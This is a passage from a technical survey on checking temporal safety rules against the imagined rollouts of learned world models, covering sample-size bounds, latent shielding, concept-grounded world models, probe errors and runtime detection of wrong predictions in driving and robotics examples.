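The first step matters because a rollout doesn't contain the past. Suppose a pedestrian was within 2 m at the latest real step, and the vehicle now proposes to speed up to 2 m/s. The monitor for the pedestrian rule is in "near now", so every rollout that begins this way breaks the rule, even if the pedestrian is far away at every imagined step. A copy that started in "clear" would miss this violation.

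If the monitor has only a joint belief over the world state and its own state, each rollout should start from a pair sampled from that belief.

### Why averages over steps are not enough

It may seem cheaper to average the predicates over all rollouts at each step and apply the formula to the averages. But the averages lose the information about which events occur in the same future. Here are two sets of three-step rollouts for the pedestrian rule, both starting from "clear":

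| Driver | Half of the rollouts | The other half | Rollouts that break the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | near at the first step only, always slow | always far, always fast | 0% |
| Reckless | near at the first step only, always fast | always far, always slow | 50% |

In both sets, the pedestrian is near at the first step in half of the rollouts, and at each step the vehicle is fast in half of the rollouts. The averages are therefore identical. Treating these events as independent gives a violation probability of 0.5 × (1 − 0.5³), or about 44%, for both drivers.

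A model that predicts only one future can have the same problem. If it learns by minimising squared error, its best prediction is the average of the possible next latents. Suppose the pedestrian will be at 1 m or 5 m with equal probability. A linear probe that gives the correct distance in both cases will give 3 m for the average latent. This counts as far, although the pedestrian is close in half of the possible futures. One rollout is enough only if the world is deterministic and the model predicts it correctly.

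### How many rollouts to sample

Each rollout either breaks the rule or doesn't. Let p be the probability of a violation according to the model, and $\hat p$ the share of violations among m independent rollouts. Hoeffding's inequality states that

$$P(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$$

To keep the right-hand side at or below δ, one needs

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

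For an error of 0.05 with 95% confidence, this is 3.689 / 0.005 = 737.8, so 738 rollouts are enough. The number doesn't depend on the length of the rollouts, the size of the latent or the complexity of the formula.

Increasing accuracy takes many more rollouts than increasing confidence. Reducing the error to 0.01 requires 18,445 rollouts. A controller that checks ten actions per second makes 36,000 checks in an hour, and 2,837 rollouts per check would keep all 36,000 estimates within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

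Hoeffding's inequality requires too many rollouts to be practical for very small risks. If the limit is a 0.01% risk per action, estimating the risk to within 0.01 percentage points would require 184 million rollouts. But if no rollout breaks the rule, about 30,000 are enough to conclude that the risk is below the limit, because a true risk of 0.01% would produce that many rollouts without a violation less than 5% of the time.

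All these figures bound the error in estimating what the model predicts, not what will happen in the world. If the model never predicts that a pedestrian might step out from behind a van, no such pedestrian will appear in 738 rollouts or in any larger number.

### When the bound reaches the real world

*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) gives a condition under which the estimate also holds for the world. The condition limits the model's one-step error α, the most the model can misjudge the probability of any event at the next step. These errors can add up to nα over n steps, so keeping the total model error to at most 0.05 over 30 steps requires an α of at most about 0.0017.

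The actual error can come close to the sum nα. If a pedestrian steps out with probability 0.001 at each time step and the model never predicts it, the model underestimates the 30-step risk by 0.0296, while nα is 0.03.

Verifying such a small α is hard even in a grid world with four actions and four possible next states, where Goodall and Belardinelli's bound on the data needed is about 37 million trials of each action from a state. No comparable count exists for camera images. They argue that the training loss of DreamerV3, a widely used recurrent world model, reduces the relevant error, but this doesn't show how large the remaining error is.

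### Latent shielding

A shield is a filter that replaces an agent's action if it might lead to a violation. Early shields needed a handwritten model of the environment. In *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, He, León and Belardinelli (2021) used a learned world model instead and called the method latent shielding.

The rules come from a fragment of linear temporal logic that allows "next", "until" and "eventually", but not "always", and applies "not" only to atomic predicates. "The agent never enters a red square" therefore becomes "the agent is not in a red square until the episode has ended". Both rules in the experiments have this form, so in effect they forbid a state. A network labels each imagined latent as safe or unsafe, and a rollout counts as a violation if any of its latents is labeled unsafe. The shield keeps no monitor state from earlier steps.

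In one task, an agent sees a grid world as images and looks two steps ahead. In the other, a car drives towards the edge of a cliff and looks six steps ahead, while its controls sometimes repeat the previous action. The table shows the average number of violations per test episode. The last column is an older shield that looks ahead in the simulator itself:

| Task | No shield | Latent shielding | Simulator shield |
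|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | 2.25 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Randomly generated grids | 33.7 | 4.50 | 0 |
| Cliff, controls stick 10% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cliff, controls stick 50% of the time | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Latent shielding removed most violations in the grids without access to the simulator's code. However, it used at most 20 rollouts per action, and with 20 rollouts Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error at 0.30 with 95% confidence. The agent also had to break the rules during training to learn to recognize violations, and did so 1,262 times on average in the fixed grid.

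### Longer look-ahead, and rules about history

The 2023 method by Goodall and Belardinelli samples 512 rollouts and allows an action only if at least 99% of them are safe, so six violations are enough to block it. They tested it on five Atari games, with one training run per game. Compared with the same agent without a shield, violations during training fell from 427,476 to 10,936 in KungFuMaster, but only from 73,641 to 40,147 in Seaquest. The rules again concern single states. (*Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) extends the method to continuous environments.)

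Each rollout has only 15 imagined steps, although the shield looks 30 steps ahead. A learned critic covers the rest by estimating the expected cost of later violations. The shorter rollouts limit the build-up of prediction errors, but using the critic brings back the problem with averages. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, a rollout counts as a violation only if its estimated cost reaches about 75% of the cost of a violation. A rollout that ends in a state with a 50% risk of a later violation would therefore count as safe.

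*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) extends shielding to rules that depend on history. It pairs each state of the environment with a state of the rule's automaton, then rolls out these pairs using the procedure above.

The 2023 shield checks whether the agent would break the rule if it kept following its usual policy, whereas RECREG checks whether a backup policy, trained only for safety, could still keep the risk below a limit after the proposed action. The agent may therefore approach a dangerous place as long as it can still get away. The limits for single actions must add up to the permitted risk for the whole run. With a permitted risk of 1% over 100 steps, an even split allows only 0.01% per action, which requires 30,000 clean rollouts.

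In small environments with finitely many states, RECREG met its safety target in almost all cases. The proof for learned models is flawed, though, because it bounds the model's error by only half of nα. The pedestrian behind the van is a counterexample to that bound, so an engineer should use the full nα.

For images, Goodall and Belardinelli combine RECREG with DreamerV3 and no longer track the automaton separately. Instead, a network predicts from each latent whether the rule has been broken. This is single-latent decoding, but the network's training signal also updates the recurrent model, which encourages it to keep the relevant history in the latent. One of the two rules they tested in Seaquest requires the agent to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, which takes 31 automaton states to track. Their agent earned more reward than agents trained with the other methods and had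 a low violation rate.

This is the closest existing test of a history rule on imagined latents, but it measures only behaviour. It doesn't show whether the latents distinguish all 31 states or how often the predicted verdicts are right. Tracking the automaton separately would remove one source of error, because its transitions are known exactly.

### Latents made of predicates

Another approach is to make the latent itself a list of predicates. Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, call this a concept-grounded world model. An encoder turns an image of a grid world into a number between 0 and 1 for each statement such as "the agent is in cell (1, 2)". The part that predicts the next state has no learned parameters. It applies transition rules such as:

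(agent in (1, 2) and action "right" and no wall in (1, 3)) → next, agent in (1, 3)

A temporal formula can be evaluated directly on the predicted states, without a probe.

Only the encoder has to learn, and it does so without labels for single images. In the larger of their two environments, an agent must step on a button to open a door between two rooms, avoid lava and reach a goal. Each training run has three labels: whether the agent ever reached the goal, whether it ever stepped on lava and whether the door ever opened. The training loss combines four terms:

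- The formulas for these three events must match the labels.
- General rules must hold in every run, for example that there is exactly one agent.
- The state that the transition rules predict must match the state the encoder reads from the next image.
- Early in training, a further term keeps the readings from settling at 0 or 1 too soon.

Learning from labels on whole runs encourages shortcuts, and the general rules add a new one. For example, an encoder that never detects an agent perfectly satisfies the rule "if the agent moves right, stays where it was and there is no door in the way, there is a wall to its right", because its "if" part is never true. Andreoni and colleagues therefore block the training signal from changing the "if" part of such rules. With this block and the early-training term, the average F1 over all predicates was 1.00 on encoded images. It fell to 0.25 without the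 block and 0.63 without the early-training term.

They compared the method with LeWorldModel, whose encoder and predictor are both neural networks. They gave it a separate latent vector for each grid cell, and a linear probe learned to read the predicates from encoded images with true labels. The table shows the F1 for the agent and the door, the two things that change during a run:

| Model and number of training runs | Encoded image | 10 imagined steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
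|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-grounded, 3,200 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Concept-grounded, 50 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| LeWorldModel with probe, 3,200 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| LeWorldModel with probe, 50 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

Both models were equally accurate on real images, so testing only encoded latents would have missed the difference. The neural model's F1 for walls, lava and other fixed objects was still 1.00 after 40 steps. An average over all predicates would therefore hide most of the drop in F1 for the moving objects that many safety rules are about.

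The perfect score at step 40 mainly reflects the encoder's accuracy, because exact rules applied to a correct first state always produce correct later states. A third model uses the same rules, but its encoder identified the first state poorly, with an F1 of only 0.51 for the agent and the door, and its score after 40 steps was 0.42.

The predicted states were also good enough for planning. The planner searched for actions that make "the agent eventually reaches the goal" true on the imagined trace. In a version with a button and a door but no lava, the planner solved 100% of the test cases given only the first image. LeWorldModel, which received a new image every five actions, solved 37.8%. In another version, the door opens and closes at every step once the agent has pressed the button. With new transition rules and its original encoder, the concept-grounded model solved 94.9%. LeWorldModel,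 which had no transition rules to replace and was not retrained, solved 7.2%.

These experiments assume that the rules are complete, the world is deterministic and every predicate is visible in a single image. Street traffic meets none of these conditions. The experiments also don't test safety rules that depend on past states, though a monitor for such rules could run on the predicted states without changes.

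### Probes on imagined latents

A probe trained on encoded latents can fail on imagined ones for two reasons. The model may have predicted the wrong future, such as an agent in the wrong cell, or the imagined latent may contain the right information in a slightly different form that the probe decodes incorrectly. Andreoni and colleagues attribute LeWorldModel's decline to accumulating prediction errors. This is plausible, since the decline was worse with less training data, but they trained their probe only on encoded latents, so the experiment can't separate the two causes.

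A second probe, trained on imagined latents labeled with what really happened after the same actions, could show whether an error comes from the first probe or from the model's prediction. If the second probe reads the predicates correctly, the latents contained the information and the first probe was at fault. If it also fails, the model's prediction is the more likely cause. In a world with random events, a single rollout can differ from what happened without being wrong, so the test should instead check whether events occur as often in rollouts as in reality.

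LeWorldModel's original design, which encodes the whole image as one vector, appears to do far worse. Its F1 for the agent and the door fell from 0.90 on encoded images to 0.00 after ten imagined steps. This drop is weak evidence that the predictions themselves were useless, because it includes losses from compression and reconstruction. The probe read a detailed feature map inside the encoder for real images, but a reconstruction of that map from the compressed vector for imagined latents.

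In experiments by Waldner and colleagues, such errors made a robot arm comply with a rule less often. After a single push, the probe and the world model misplaced the cube by 23% of a cell's width on average, and by at least 143% in the worst 1% of cases. The arm complied with the rule in 64.7% of runs with probe readings and in 93% with true positions.

Their planner uses a logic of obligations and permissions rather than evaluating temporal formulas on its rollouts. It checks each imagined push separately for an illegal position, so an imagined visit to a cell doesn't count as history for later steps of the same rollout. If the cube must visit a check-in cell before it may enter the centre, for example, a monitor that updated at each step of the rollout could determine in advance that checking in and then crossing the centre is lawful.

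The planner also checks only the positions where the cube comes to rest. The arm kept the cube entirely out of the centre cell in 83.3% of runs judged by those positions, but in only 65.5% judged by the whole path. Even perfect predictions of the resting positions would miss violations that happen while the cube is moving.

Prediction errors are more harmful when a planner chooses among many plans. A planner that rejects every plan with a predicted violation still keeps the unsafe plans that the model wrongly predicts to be safe. Such errors can be more common among the plans it carries out than in a random sample of rollouts. Engineers should therefore measure probe errors on the plans that the planner selects.

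### Detecting wrong predictions during a run

Disagreement between several copies of a model is a common warning sign that its predictions may be wrong, but Cao and Bansal (2026) show in *When World Models Lie* that this check can fail. They trained a world model on a simulated car and then added a slippery zone where the car moves 1.5 times as fast. The copies had all learned from the same data, so they made the same wrong predictions, and their disagreement stayed below the alarm threshold until the car crashed. A second method, which checks whether the estimated safety of successive states is consistent, also failed, because the safety estimates came from the same wrong model.

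Cao and Bansal propose comparing the predicted latent with the latent that the encoder computes from the next image. Recent differences between the two set the radius of a ball around the next prediction, and the safety filter uses the worst safety value it finds in that ball. When the model predicts well, the ball is small and the filter rarely intervenes. In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose immediately, and the filter steered the car away in time.

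Another test of the method replayed recorded attempts by a real robot arm to throw a tomato into a bin. When the filter received outdated images, the best competing method rescued half as many failing attempts as this method. In a simulated task with a changed world model, the disagreement method had fewer failures, but it often stopped the robot from finishing.

The method adjusts its radius using adaptive conformal inference, which enlarges the radius after an error falls outside it and can shrink it otherwise. A theorem limits how often errors exceed the radius, provided that new runs come from the same source as the calibration runs. With the settings from the simulated arm, the limit is a share of

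$$0.2 + 0.1 + \frac{17}{T}$$

of the steps in a run of length T, with 95% probability. For 100 steps that is 47%. The theorem is therefore much weaker evidence for the method than the experiments are.

Comparing latents can also miss errors. The encoder receives the predicted latent as one of its inputs, so a wrong prediction can influence the latent used to check it. The comparison also can't detect errors in a quantity that the latent omits, such as the cart's position in the pole-balancing example. And it covers only one step at a time, so it can't reveal an error in a 30-step forecast before the action is taken.

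Cao and Bansal define safety as avoiding a set of failure states, not as satisfying a temporal formula. A monitor could extend the idea to formulas by placing a ball around every imagined latent and using the balls as the error bounds in the indirect method of Lindemann and colleagues. The balls would have to grow with the number of imagined steps, so with a long look-ahead the monitor might soon return only "uncertain".

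### Known rules or learned predictions

A latent made of predicates is easy to check and change, but someone must know the rules for how the predicates evolve, and a wrong rule causes the same error in every rollout. A neural latent can represent motion and appearance that nobody has written rules for, but its predicates depend on probes that may work on real images and fail a second into an imagined future.

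Not every part of the system has to be learned. The monitor's transitions follow from the formula, so there is little reason to learn them if the predicates can be decoded. Some facts about the world are just as certain, such as that a wall stays in place, but other road users need learned predictions. Andreoni and colleagues suggest such hybrids as future work. In driving, a hybrid could usefully look ahead only as far as the probes for moving objects remained reliable, and the vehicle would have to drive slowly enough to stop within that time.
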